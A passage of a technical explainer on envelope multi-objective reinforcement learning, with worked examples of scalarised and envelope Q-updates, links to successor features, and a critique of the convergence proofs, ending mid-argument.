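# Envelope multi-objective reinforcement learning: training one agent for preferences not yet known

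## Several objectives and an unknown preference

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once. A delivery robot, for instance, should be fast and should also avoid collisions. How much each goal matters relative to the others is often unknown while the agent trains, or it changes later. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) proposed one method for this situation, called envelope Q-learning. It uses a single neural network that receives a list of importance weights along with the agent's current circumstances, and returns behaviour suited to those weights.

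### From one reward to several

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It then receives a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The agent tries to maximize its discounted return $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less.

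The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on. Under the best policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

In words, an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Q-learning keeps an estimate of every Q-value and repeatedly moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of this equation, using transitions the agent has experienced. Once the estimates are accurate, the agent behaves optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

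With $m$ objectives, the reward, the return and the Q-value each become a vector of $m$ numbers, one per objective. States, actions and transitions do not change. Because returns are now vectors, there is no longer a complete ranking of policies. If one policy is faster and another is safer, neither is better until somebody decides how much speed a unit of safety is worth.

A preference $\omega$ records such a decision as a vector of non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to one. The utility of a vector return $R$ under $\omega$ is the weighted sum $\omega^\top R = \omega_1 R_1 + \dots + \omega_m R_m$. Weighting each reward as it arrives and then adding up gives the same total as adding up first and weighting at the end, so fixing $\omega$ turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a single reward.

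That property gives some force to an objection against the entire field. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, discuss it as Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal is an adequate account of all goals and purposes. The objection is hard to dispute for a weighted sum with known weights, since converting the objectives to a scalar takes one line of code. But the conversion requires knowing the weights $\omega$ before training starts.

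Without $\omega$, an algorithm can still discard some policies. One return Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The returns that no other return dominates form the Pareto front. Improving one of them on any objective means doing worse on another. The convex coverage set contains only the returns on the Pareto front that have the highest utility for at least one preference. An agent that can produce every return in this set can achieve the highest possible utility for any $\omega$, provided that utility is a weighted sum.

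### Three actions and the weights that select them

A problem with a single decision illustrates these sets. The agent chooses one of three actions. Action A yields the vector reward (1, 0), action B yields (0, 1), and action C yields (0.6, 0.6). Let $w$ be the weight on objective 1 and $1-w$ the weight on objective 2. Then A has utility $w$, B has utility $1-w$, and C has utility 0.6 for every $w$.

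| Preference | A: (1, 0) | B: (0, 1) | C: (0.6, 0.6) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | A |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | B |
| (0, 1) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | B |

Action A is best when $w$ is above 0.6, B is best when $w$ is below 0.4, and C is best when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, with ties at the two thresholds. All three returns belong to the convex coverage set.

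Suppose a designer trains one policy for objective 1 alone and another for objective 2 alone, hoping to blend them later. The training produces A and B. A user who weighs the objectives equally gets 0.5 from either, while C would have given 0.6. Choosing between A and B at random does not help, because if the agent plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected utility is a weighted average of $w$ and $1-w$, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. At equal weights every such mixture is worth 0.5, so the user loses a sixth of the attainable utility. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, uses this example to separate the easily confused tasks of finding a good policy for each objective and finding a good policy for every weighting of them.

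*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) describes a maze where a guinea pig can reach one of four stashes of food per run, with hay and carrot as the two objectives. The fourth stash is worth (0.7, 0.4), so its utility is $0.4 + 0.3w$, where $w$ is the weight on the first objective. This stash is never the best choice under a weighted sum, because stash C beats it whenever $w$ is below 2/3, stash A beats it whenever $w$ is above 4/7, and these ranges together cover every weight. Yet none of the other three stashes dominates it, so it is on the Pareto front but outside the convex coverage set. Any method that relies on weighted sums, including envelope Q-learning, will miss such trade-offs.

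### Three ways for a preference to be unknown

The phrase "unknown preference" covers situations that ask rather different things of an agent.

Sometimes the preference becomes fully known only after training. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on lost working time, and pollution credits trade on an open market, so the weights are prices. But the price of credits changes daily, and the system may be too complex to replan every morning. It is then better to compute, once and in advance, a set of policies that contains a best one for any price. When the day's price is known, picking from the set is trivial.

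In other cases the preference changes while the agent is in use. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of military purchasing, where a plan may run for fifteen years and outlast several governments with different priorities. The weights change but the environment stays the same, which *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) calls the dynamic weights setting. An agent could start from its present policy and retrain after each change, but it would behave poorly until it had adapted to the new weights.

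A user may also have a preference that the agent isn't told and has to infer from evidence. In the version that Yang and colleagues study, the agent sees only scalar rewards in a new task and must find the weights that would explain them. People often can't state their own preferences either. Roijers and colleagues mention a planner who cannot say how much a beautiful view is worth when a new train line would spoil it. They argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs is harder than choosing among actual alternatives, so it can be wiser to show people the attainable outcomes and let them pick one without specifying $\omega$ explicitly.

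A network that acts optimally for any weights it is given would be enough for the transport case and most of the purchasing case. If the preference is hidden, the network also needs something else to supply the weights.

### A dialogue assistant in two phases

Yang and colleagues separate a learning phase, before the preference is known, from an adaptation phase, in which someone states the preference or the agent must infer it. They assume that computation is plentiful in the learning phase but too scarce in the adaptation phase to train a new policy. Their main illustration is an assistant that books restaurants for a user who wants the task to succeed and the conversation to be short. Someone who asks for directions while driving needs brevity, whereas someone who wants an accurate weather report may put up with several follow-up questions.

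The system is a simulated telephone line for finding restaurants in Cambridge, with a database of 110 entries. A caller can narrow the search by three criteria and ask for nine kinds of information. Each turn subtracts 1 from the brevity objective, a successful dialogue adds 20 to the success objective, and no dialogue runs beyond 25 turns. The simulator also garbles some of what the caller says, at an error rate of 15%, so the assistant has a reason to ask for confirmation.

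When is one more question worth asking? Leave discounting aside and suppose that the question raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. It adds $20\Delta$ in expectation on the success objective and costs 1 on brevity, so it pays when

$$20\,\Delta\,\omega_{\text{success}} > \omega_{\text{brevity}}.$$

With equal weights, the question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. This threshold falls to 1.25 points with a weight of 0.8 on success and rises to 20 points with a weight of 0.2. The three weightings therefore call for different assistants, because a question that is sensible under one would be a nuisance under another.

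An assistant trained on a single fixed reward has one of these thresholds built in. That reward is typically the average of the two objectives, which weights them equally for every caller. In the learning phase of the multi-objective version, the agent instead trains under many sampled preferences and keeps the two rewards separate. In the adaptation phase, it takes the caller's $\omega$ as an input and acts on it without further training.

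Yang and colleagues trained three assistants with fixed rewards for 3,000 dialogues each and tested them on 5,000 dialogues with randomly drawn user preferences. The assistant that weighted success and brevity equally succeeded in 88.2% of dialogues and took 8.9 turns on average. The one with a weight of 0.8 on brevity succeeded in 87.6% and took 7.4 turns. The one with a weight of 0.8 on success succeeded in only 85.3% and took 9.4 turns. Yang and colleagues conclude that a fixed-reward assistant does well only when the user's weights are close to those used in training.

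The averages support that conclusion only weakly. The assistant trained mainly for success was both slower and less successful than the other two, so on these figures it would be the wrong choice for any preference, including a preference for success. Yang and colleagues suspect that the success reward gives too little guidance from turn to turn because it comes only at the end of a dialogue. If so, the result reflects a training failure rather than a mismatch between user and reward. It is still evidence against setting weights by hand, since a designer who raised the weight on success got less of it. The thresholds above are stronger evidence against using one fixed reward, because they follow from the reward numbers alone.

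Hayes and colleagues argue more broadly against hand-made scalar rewards. Designers usually pick weights, train the agent, and adjust the weights until the behaviour is acceptable, without knowing what other weights would have produced. For example, a wet clutch should engage both quickly and smoothly. An initial study combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable behaviour, but a later study tried several utility functions and found better policies. Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers end up making trade-offs that belong to the people affected, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. A scalar value is also hard to interpret afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase, it is more useful to know that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the dog by half a percentage point than that it would have lowered the total value by 3.451.

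### What it costs to keep a separate policy for each preference

One remedy is to train a separate policy for each preference that might come up. There are infinitely many preferences, so in practice this means training on a grid of them. If the weights move in steps of one tenth, two objectives give 11 preferences and six give 3,003. At 3,000 dialogues per run, the dialogue assistant, which has two objectives, would need 33,000 dialogues, and a hypothetical version with six would need about nine million.

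Much of that effort is wasted. In the three-action problem, a grid in steps of one tenth returns A as the sole winner four times and B four times. Two of the remaining runs end in ties, and only the run at equal weights returns C alone. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but can miss an optimal action. With $w$ at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the four runs return B, B, A and A, so the designer never learns that C is optimal for some preferences. Hayes and colleagues describe the same problem with repeated single-preference runs in general. They note that a naive search relearns the same policy many times, or needs very small steps to be sure of finding all the optimal policies.

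Researchers found ways to reduce the amount of training. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a small number of optimal policies may cover the infinitely many weight vectors well. Their agent stores the policies it has learned. When the weights change, it picks a suitable stored policy and improves it instead of starting from scratch. They tested the idea on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the fabled animal caught between two piles of food. Other methods reduce the number of training runs by using the policies already found to choose which weights to try next.

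Barrett and Narayanan removed the need for separate runs. Their convex-hull value iteration follows the Bellman equation but stores a set of return vectors for each state and action instead of one number. Each update pools the sets stored for all actions in the next state, discards every vector that no weights would select, multiplies the rest by $\gamma$ and adds the immediate reward vector. Where several next states are possible, it forms the probability-weighted sums of their vectors and prunes again. Given a preference, the agent finds the stored vector with the highest utility and takes the corresponding action. Barrett and Narayanan prove the algorithm correct by showing that it reduces to ordinary value iteration for any fixed preference.

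One test of the method used a small grid in which an agent gathers two kinds of resource and may lose everything it carries to an enemy attack. This gives three objectives, and six policies were enough for every non-negative weighting of them. One policy, for example, goes straight through both enemy squares to fetch both resources, while another avoids all enemies and brings back only the first resource. This is good evidence that the set of policies worth keeping can be small, at least when the environment is simple.

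In other problems, many more policies may be optimal for some choice of weights. In the worst case every deterministic policy is, and a world with 4 actions and 25 states has about $10^{15}$ of them. The work per update also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Barrett and Narayanan thought this was manageable for up to about five objectives, which covered most problems then under study. Despite the word "learning" in their title, convex-hull value iteration is a planning method that requires known transition probabilities, as Hayes and colleagues note. Barrett and Narayanan did expect the same idea to carry over to agents that learn from experience.

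This becomes harder when the state is a video frame or a conversation. A table cannot hold an entry for every such state, so the agent needs a neural network to estimate its values, and a set of policies would require a set of networks. Abels and colleagues judge the 2005 method of Natarajan and Tadepalli infeasible for such states.

A preference-conditioned network removes the need for the set. It takes the state and the preference together as input and outputs a vector value function $Q(s,a,\omega)$, which gives the expected return on each objective after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy for $\omega$. Changing $\omega$ changes the policy, with no retraining and nothing extra to store. Before Yang and colleagues, Abels and colleagues had already trained one network across preferences, and an earlier method called multi-objective fitted Q-iteration also took the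 weights as an input. But an agent with a shared network can still relearn the same thing for each preference. If each learning step for $\omega$ considers only values stored under that same $\omega$, a good course of action found under one preference can go unused under a similar one, much as in the separate runs. Yang and colleagues introduced the envelope update, which lets a learning step for one preference also use the values stored under all the others.

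## The envelope update, step by step

### Making the preference an input

In *Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems* (2012), Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli made the preference an input to the value function of an agent that operates a water reservoir. At each step the agent chooses how much water to release. It loses reward on one objective when the water level rises above a flooding threshold, and on the other when it releases less than irrigation requires.

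Their method, multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, learns from a fixed batch of recorded transitions. It makes several copies of each transition, attaches a randomly drawn preference $\omega$ to each copy, and computes the weighted reward under that preference. A regression algorithm then learns to predict one number from the state, the action and the preference. In the first round this number is the weighted reward itself. In each later round $k$ the method fits

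$$Q_k(s,a,\omega) \approx \omega^\top r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s',a',\omega),$$

so the predictions reach one step further into the future every time.

The copies are valid because a preference doesn't affect how the environment behaves. A record of releasing 40 units at a certain water level, and of the level that followed, is as informative for a user who fears floods as for a farmer. One training run therefore covers all preferences, including those that no copy carried, because the regression interpolates between neighbouring weights. Castelletti and colleagues found that the single run takes less computation than separate runs once the designer needs more than a few of them.

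Abels and colleagues adapted the universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a state and a description of a goal and returns one number per action. Their conditioned network takes a weight vector in place of the goal and returns a vector for each action, so with $|A|$ actions and $m$ objectives it has $|A| \times m$ outputs. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of preference-conditioned network, $Q(s,a,\omega)$. The main difference is how they compute its training targets.

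### The scalarised update

A target is the value towards which a learning step moves $Q(s,a,\omega)$. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received the vector reward $r$ and reached $s'$. The scalarised update of Abels and colleagues computes the target for $\omega$ as

$$y_{\text{scal}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*,\omega), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\, \omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega).$$

In this formula, the preference determines which stored vectors the update compares and supplies the weights for choosing among them. The weighted sum affects only the choice of the next action, and the target stays a vector.

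Weighting both sides by $\omega$ gives

$$\omega^\top y_{\text{scal}} = \omega^\top r + \gamma \max_{a'} \omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega),$$

which is the ordinary Q-learning target for the scalar reward $\omega^\top r$. In a table, where a change to one entry leaves the others alone, the scalarised update is therefore just Q-learning run once per preference, and it is as reliable as Q-learning. Yang and colleagues write that scalarised updates lead to sub-optimal policies. Given this equation, that can only be a claim about limited training or about the errors of a neural network.

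A learning step for $\omega$ doesn't use the vectors stored under other preferences, but neighbouring preferences still affect one another because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This side effect can spread errors as easily as good values.

### The envelope filter and the full operator

Yang and colleagues let the learning step for $\omega$ search the entries of all preferences. Their envelope filter $\mathcal{H}$ takes the next state and the preference, and returns a vector:

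$$(\mathcal{H}Q)(s',\omega) = \arg_Q \max_{a',\,\omega'}\; \omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega').$$

The notation $\arg_Q$ means that the filter returns the vector that attains the maximum, and not the maximum itself. The full operator adds the immediate reward and the discount:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a,\omega) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(\mathcal{H}Q)(s',\omega)\big].$$

For one transition and one preference $\omega$, the agent first looks up the vectors stored for $s'$ under every next action $a'$ and every preference $\omega'$. It computes the utility of each vector with the weights in $\omega$ and keeps the vector with the highest utility. It then multiplies that vector by $\gamma$ and adds $r$. There are infinitely many preferences, so in practice the search covers only a sample of them.

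The user's preference $\omega$ supplies the weights throughout, so the maximum over $\omega'$ does not let the agent switch to a preference that is easier to satisfy. The variable $\omega'$ only indexes the network's value estimates, since an estimate made for one preference might also be useful for $\omega$.

The filter also returns a whole vector. Picking the best number for each objective separately would combine (2, 9) and (9, 2) into (9, 9), which may be more than any policy can achieve. Abels and colleagues tested a related shortcut from the earlier literature, in which the agent learns the best possible return on each objective in isolation and weights those returns when it acts. It did poorly. They argue that these returns do not capture the trade-offs between objectives, so the shortcut can only work where one objective outweighs all the others.

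If the search allows only $\omega' = \omega$, the envelope update reduces to the scalarised one. The envelope filter searches those entries and others, so its target never has lower utility for $\omega$ than the scalarised target computed from the same network. Yang and colleagues therefore call their update more optimistic.

### Two entries in the wrong places

Take two preferences, $\omega_1 = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $\omega_2 = (0.2, 0.8)$, and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent takes an action, receives the reward (0, 0) and reaches a state $s'$ with only one available action. After that action, it can take one of two branches, which lead to returns of (9, 2) and (2, 9), measured from $s'$. The policy for $\omega_1$ should take the first branch and the policy for $\omega_2$ the second. Suppose the network has the two vectors swapped, so that it predicts (2, 9) for $\omega_1$ and (9, 2) for $\omega_2$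 at $s'$.

| Vector stored for $s'$ | Stored under | Utility for $\omega_1$ | Utility for $\omega_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9) | $\omega_1$ | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| (9, 2) | $\omega_2$ | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The scalarised update for $\omega_1$ uses only the first row, whose vector has a utility of 3.4, so its target is $0.9 \times (2, 9) = (1.8, 8.1)$. The envelope update for $\omega_1$ also uses the second row and picks its vector because the utility there is higher, at 7.6. Its target is therefore $0.9 \times (9, 2) = (8.1, 1.8)$. For $\omega_2$ the targets are swapped, with (8.1, 1.8) for the scalarised update and (1.8, 8.1) for the envelope update.

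Yang and colleagues illustrate this situation with a diagram of two returns on the convex coverage set, each stored under the preference that the other suits. The scalarised update searches along one preference and arrives at a third return that is not optimal, although the network has already stored a better return under the other preference.

The scalarised update would still reach the right vector eventually, because the agent has a choice of actions at the fork. Once learning steps for $\omega_1$ have started from $s'$ and used correct values at the fork, the entry for $s'$ under $\omega_1$ moves to (9, 2). Later learning steps from $s$ can then correct the entry for $s$. Each further state between the fork and $s$ would add another round of learning steps. The envelope update avoids this delay because the right vector is already available under $\omega_2$. If it were not stored under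 any preference, either update would have to carry the values back from the fork one state at a time.

The example favours the envelope update more than many real cases would, because $s'$ has only one action. If $s'$ had one action per branch, and the network had stored (9, 2) for one and (2, 9) for the other under $\omega_1$, the scalarised update would also pick (9, 2). The envelope update helps only when the stored values for one preference are less up to date than those for another. That can happen early in training, or when the agent has explored a good route mostly under one preference. Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration already used the same recorded transitions to train the values for all preferences. The envelope update also shares the values computed from those transitions across preferences.

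A vector value function is matched if, in every state and for every preference $\omega$, no entry stored under another preference has higher utility for $\omega$ than the best entry stored under $\omega$. With a matched value function, the two updates produce targets of equal utility. The exact optimal values are matched, because the best policy for another preference cannot have higher utility for $\omega$ than the best policy for $\omega$. The envelope update therefore changes how training proceeds, but not the utilities that a perfectly trained network would predict. How much it helps depends on how often networks are badly matched during training, which has to be measured in experiments.

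### What "envelope" means

With two objectives, the preference is $(w, 1-w)$, and the utility of each stored vector traces a straight line as $w$ runs from 0 to 1. The vector (2, 9) gives the line $9 - 7w$, which falls from 9 to 2. The vector (9, 2) gives $2 + 7w$, which rises from 2 to 9. The lines cross at $w = 0.5$, where both utilities are 5.5.

The envelope is the upper edge of this picture, the highest utility available at each preference. It follows the falling line to the crossing and then the rising line, forming a V. In the swapped network, the scalarised update for $\omega_1$ uses the lower line's value at $w = 0.8$, which is 3.4, while the envelope filter uses the upper line's value, 7.6. At the crossing the two lines are equal, so the filter may return either vector.

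Adding the vector (6, 6), which is worth 6 at every preference, would replace the bottom of the V with a flat line between $w = 3/7$ and $w = 4/7$. Adding (5, 5) instead would change nothing because, like the guinea pig's fourth stash, it lies below the edge everywhere.

With more objectives, the lines become planes, but the idea is the same. Barrett and Narayanan's convex-hull value iteration explicitly stores the vectors that touch the upper edge. The envelope filter finds only the best one for the current $\omega$, and the network replaces the stored sets.

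When an action can lead to several next states, the operator applies the filter in each state and averages the selected vectors, which may come from different preferences. Because utility is a weighted sum, the utility of this average equals the average of the vectors' utilities, so no other selection could produce an average with higher utility under $\omega$.

### Why the network has to store vectors

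The filter must compare entries by their utility under $\omega_1$, which can't be computed from a single utility stored under $\omega_2$. In the swapped example, a network with scalar outputs would hold 3.4 under both preferences, and nothing would indicate that a better option exists. The 3.4 stored under $\omega_2$ could stand for (9, 2), which is worth 7.6 under $\omega_1$, or for (3.4, 3.4), which is worth only 3.4.

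Storing the vector is simpler than recovering it from the way the scalar output changes with the weights, and requires only a larger output layer. Recovery is possible in principle. With two objectives, the height and slope of a line determine both numbers in the vector. But the network would have to predict both height and slope accurately, and its outputs would have to describe the same policy at all nearby preferences.

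Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration in its original form cannot use an envelope update, because its value function returns weighted utilities, which don't keep the information that other preferences will need. Yang and colleagues define their values as vectors to keep that information.

Vector outputs also seem to help when the update does not compare preferences. Abels and colleagues tested this in Minecart, a game in which a cart mines and sells two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel. They measured regret, the difference between the best policy's utility and the agent's. Two of their baseline networks, one with vector outputs and one with scalar outputs, trained only on preferences drawn at random from those already encountered. When the preference weights drifted continually, average regret per episode was 0.278 for the vector network and 0.435 for the scalar network. When the weights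 changed rarely but sharply, it was 0.288 for the vector network and 0.338 for the scalar network.

This is probably because a vector target gives the network a separate error for each objective, while a scalar target gives only the total error. Vectors have this advantage with the scalarised update too, so it should not count as evidence for the envelope update.

### The same maximum in successor features

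A similar maximum had already appeared in research on transfer between tasks. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) consider tasks in the same environment that differ only in their rewards. They write the reward as $\phi(s,a,s')^\top w$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features, such as which kind of object the agent has just picked up, and $w$ contains the task's weights. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sum of $\phi$ after taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$. The value of that policy on any task is $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$.

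If $\phi$ is the vector reward and $w$ the preference, successor features are the vector value function of a fixed policy. The set-up differs in that task weights may be negative, for instance for objects to avoid. Also, as Abels and colleagues point out, the split into rewards and weights is given in multi-objective problems, whereas a transfer agent may have to learn it.

Given a library of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and a new $w$, generalised policy improvement chooses the action

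$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i}\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w.$$

This is the search in the envelope filter, with stored policies in place of stored preferences, but the agent performs it when it acts. In training, the target for policy $\pi_i$ is $\phi + \gamma\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s',a')$, which always uses the successor features of $\pi_i$ itself. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, Barreto and colleagues let all the stored policies influence the choice of the next action $a'$ in the target, but the vector still came from $\pi_i$. The swapped example has only one next action, so this procedure would produce the scalarised target (1.8, 8.1).

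Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replaced the library with one network $\psi(s,a,z)$, where $z$ is the weight vector for which a policy is optimal. This is very nearly a preference-conditioned network. Its one-step training target is

$$\phi + \gamma\,\psi(s',a',z), \qquad a' = \arg\max_{b}\, \psi(s',b,z)^\top z,$$

which is the scalarised update under another name. When it acts on a task $w$, the agent takes the maximum of $\psi(s,a,z)^\top w$ over actions and over a set of candidate vectors $z$ that the designer chooses. If the only candidate is $w$ itself, the agent acts just as a preference-conditioned network does.

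| Method | Values in the training target for $\omega$ | Values that decide the action for $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration | Utilities stored under $\omega$ | Utilities stored under $\omega$ |
| Conditioned network, scalarised update | Vectors stored under $\omega$ | Vectors stored under $\omega$ |
| Successor features with generalised policy improvement | Vectors of the policy in training | Vectors of all stored policies |
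| Universal successor features | Vectors stored under $\omega$ | Vectors stored under all candidates |
| Envelope Q-learning | Vectors stored under all preferences | Vectors stored under $\omega$ |

Envelope Q-learning and universal successor features thus use the same maximum over preferences, the first when computing targets and the second when choosing actions. When an envelope agent acts, it uses only the entries for the preference it has received. Mathematically, an agent could search across preferences at both stages.

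Later work has mostly built on taking the maximum when the agent acts. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) states the rule for vector returns and uses it to choose which preference weights to train on next. The candidates are the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes, such as $w = 0.5$ at the bottom of the V. The largest loss in utility from using the stored policies always occurs at one of these weights. The method picks the corner weight where generalised policy improvement gains most over the best single stored policy. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks that also differ in how the environment responds. In a grid world, its agent chose the right action in 93.6% of cases on unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics,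 against 86.7% for universal successor features.

Taking a maximum over stored vectors only selects one of them, so it cannot produce a new compromise. Borsa and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who wants both coffee and food. The agent has learned one policy that goes straight to the best café and another that goes straight to the best restaurant. Several other places serve both, but reaching them requires a small detour that neither policy makes. Generalised policy improvement over these two policies is therefore suboptimal for most weightings of coffee and food. The envelope filter has the same limit within a single step, so training must discover good compromises in some other way.

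### Why policy improvement does not vouch for the envelope update

Generalised policy improvement comes with a guarantee. Suppose the estimated value of each stored policy is within $\epsilon$ of its true value for all states and actions. Then Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With exact estimates, the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. If the estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it can fall short of any of those policies by at most $20\epsilon$.

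The reasoning is easiest to follow when $\epsilon = 0$. In that case, $Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi_i$. The combined policy takes the action with the highest such value across all the policies. In the next state, it could keep following the policy that gave this value and achieve that expected return. It switches to another policy only if the expected return from there is at least as high, and the same holds in every later state. When different policies are best in different states, the combined policy can do better than all of them.

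This argument holds only if $\pi_i$ is a policy that the agent could actually follow. If a stored vector describes a return that no policy achieves, a high number may simply be wrong. At the fork, the correct entries are (9, 2) under $\omega_1$ and (2, 9) under $\omega_2$. Suppose the network overestimates the first number of the second vector and stores (8, 9) instead. For $\omega_2$, the utility rises only from 7.6 to 8.8, because objective 1 has a weight of 0.2. For $\omega_1$, the utility of the same vector rises from 3.4 to 8.2, which is more than the 7.6 of the correct entry. The envelope target for $\omega_1$ therefore becomes (7.2, 8.1), with a utility of 7.38, although no policy can achieve more than 6.84. The scalarised target would have been the correct (8.1, 1.8).

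An entry stored under $\omega_2$ needs to be accurate mainly on the objectives that $\omega_2$ weights heavily, yet the envelope update may use it for a preference with quite different weights. Searching over more candidates adds to the problem, because a maximum over noisy estimates favours those with positive errors and so tends to be too high. Suppose all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The maximum over two actions is then too high by 0.56 on average, while the maximum over the 100 candidates from two actions and 50 preferences is too high by 2.51. The errors of a single network are not independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

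Methods that take the maximum when acting are exposed to the same kind of error. Barreto and colleagues warn that an overestimated value may determine the action, so in one of their experiments the agent keeps updating whichever stored policy supplied the maximum. Borsa and colleagues appear to have met the problem in practice. They trained an agent in a three-dimensional room with four types of object, on four tasks that each rewarded one type, and then tested it on new weightings without further learning. Adding the new task's own weight vector to the candidates sometimes made the agent perform worse, especially when some weights were negative. Their likely explanation is that the network's predictions for that vector were inaccurate. Their performance bound allows for this because an extra candidate can bring the stored policies closer to the new task but still loosen the bound through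 its own approximation error.

If the agent uses the maximum only to choose actions, such an error can lead it to choose a bad one. In an envelope update, the error also enters the target for another preference, and from there it can enter the targets of earlier states. Later learning steps under $\omega_2$ may correct the original entry, after which new targets no longer copy the error from it.

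Impossible returns come from the network's initial outputs and approximation errors, not from the operator itself. If every vector stored for the next states is the return of some policy, then so is the envelope target, because an agent can take action $a$ and then, in each next state, follow the policy whose vector was selected. During training, no known $\epsilon$ bounds the distance between the impossible returns and the values of real policies, so we cannot apply the guarantee above. The intermediate estimates in ordinary Q-learning need not be the values of any policy either. Q-learning is justified because repeated updates shrink the error from any starting point, and Yang and colleagues rely on a similar argument for the envelope operator.

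## What the convergence proofs establish

The error in ordinary Q-learning shrinks because updating every entry in any two tables of Q-values multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. Yang and colleagues set out to prove the same for the envelope operator $\mathcal{T}$. Their conclusion holds, but one of the theorems they use to reach it is false as stated.

### A distance that compares utilities

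Yang and colleagues measure how far apart two vector value functions are by

$$d(Q,Q') = \sup_{s,a,\omega}\,\big|\omega^\top\big(Q(s,a,\omega)-Q'(s,a,\omega)\big)\big|.$$

For each state, action and preference $\omega$, this formula weights the two functions' vectors for $\omega$ with that same $\omega$ and computes the gap in utility. The distance is the largest such gap.

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022), which presents a later method with a preference-conditioned network, uses the same distance and checks it against the axioms for a metric. The distance is never negative, it is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. But a metric is zero only between identical functions, and $d$ is a pseudo-metric because it can be zero between different functions whose vectors have the same utility.

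A stored vector can be badly wrong without increasing $d$. At the fork in the earlier example, the correct vector for the preference (0.8, 0.2) is (9, 2), with a utility of 7.6. The vector (5, 18) has the same utility under that preference, so storing it there instead does not count as an error. Under (0.2, 0.8), however, (5, 18) is worth 15.4, about twice what any policy can achieve. The envelope update can spread this kind of error.

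### The three theorems

Let $Q^*(s,a,\omega)$ be the vector return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best policy for $\omega$. The first theorem states that $Q^*$ is a fixed point, $Q^* = \mathcal{T}Q^*$. Searching the entries of other preferences does not improve the result, because each preference's own entry is already optimal for it. The proof shows that $d(Q^*,\mathcal{T}Q^*)=0$, which is slightly weaker than the theorem. The utilities are equal, but the vectors may differ where two solutions tie.

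The second theorem states that the operator is a contraction. For any two bounded functions,

$$d(\mathcal{T}Q,\mathcal{T}Q') \le \gamma\, d(Q,Q').$$

The third theorem states that $d(\mathcal{T}^nQ,Q^*)$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, whatever the starting function $Q$. It adapts Banach's fixed-point theorem, which states that repeatedly applying a contraction on a complete metric space converges to a single fixed point from any starting point. With a pseudo-metric, the limit is unique only up to distance zero. If the second theorem held, each sweep (one exact update of all entries) would multiply the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps would bring the error below 1% of its initial size.

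### The step that fails

The usual contraction argument is short. Suppose that the best value in state $s'$ is higher under $Q$ than under $Q'$, and let $a^*$ be the best action under $Q$. Since $Q'$ has a maximum at least as high as its value at $a^*$,

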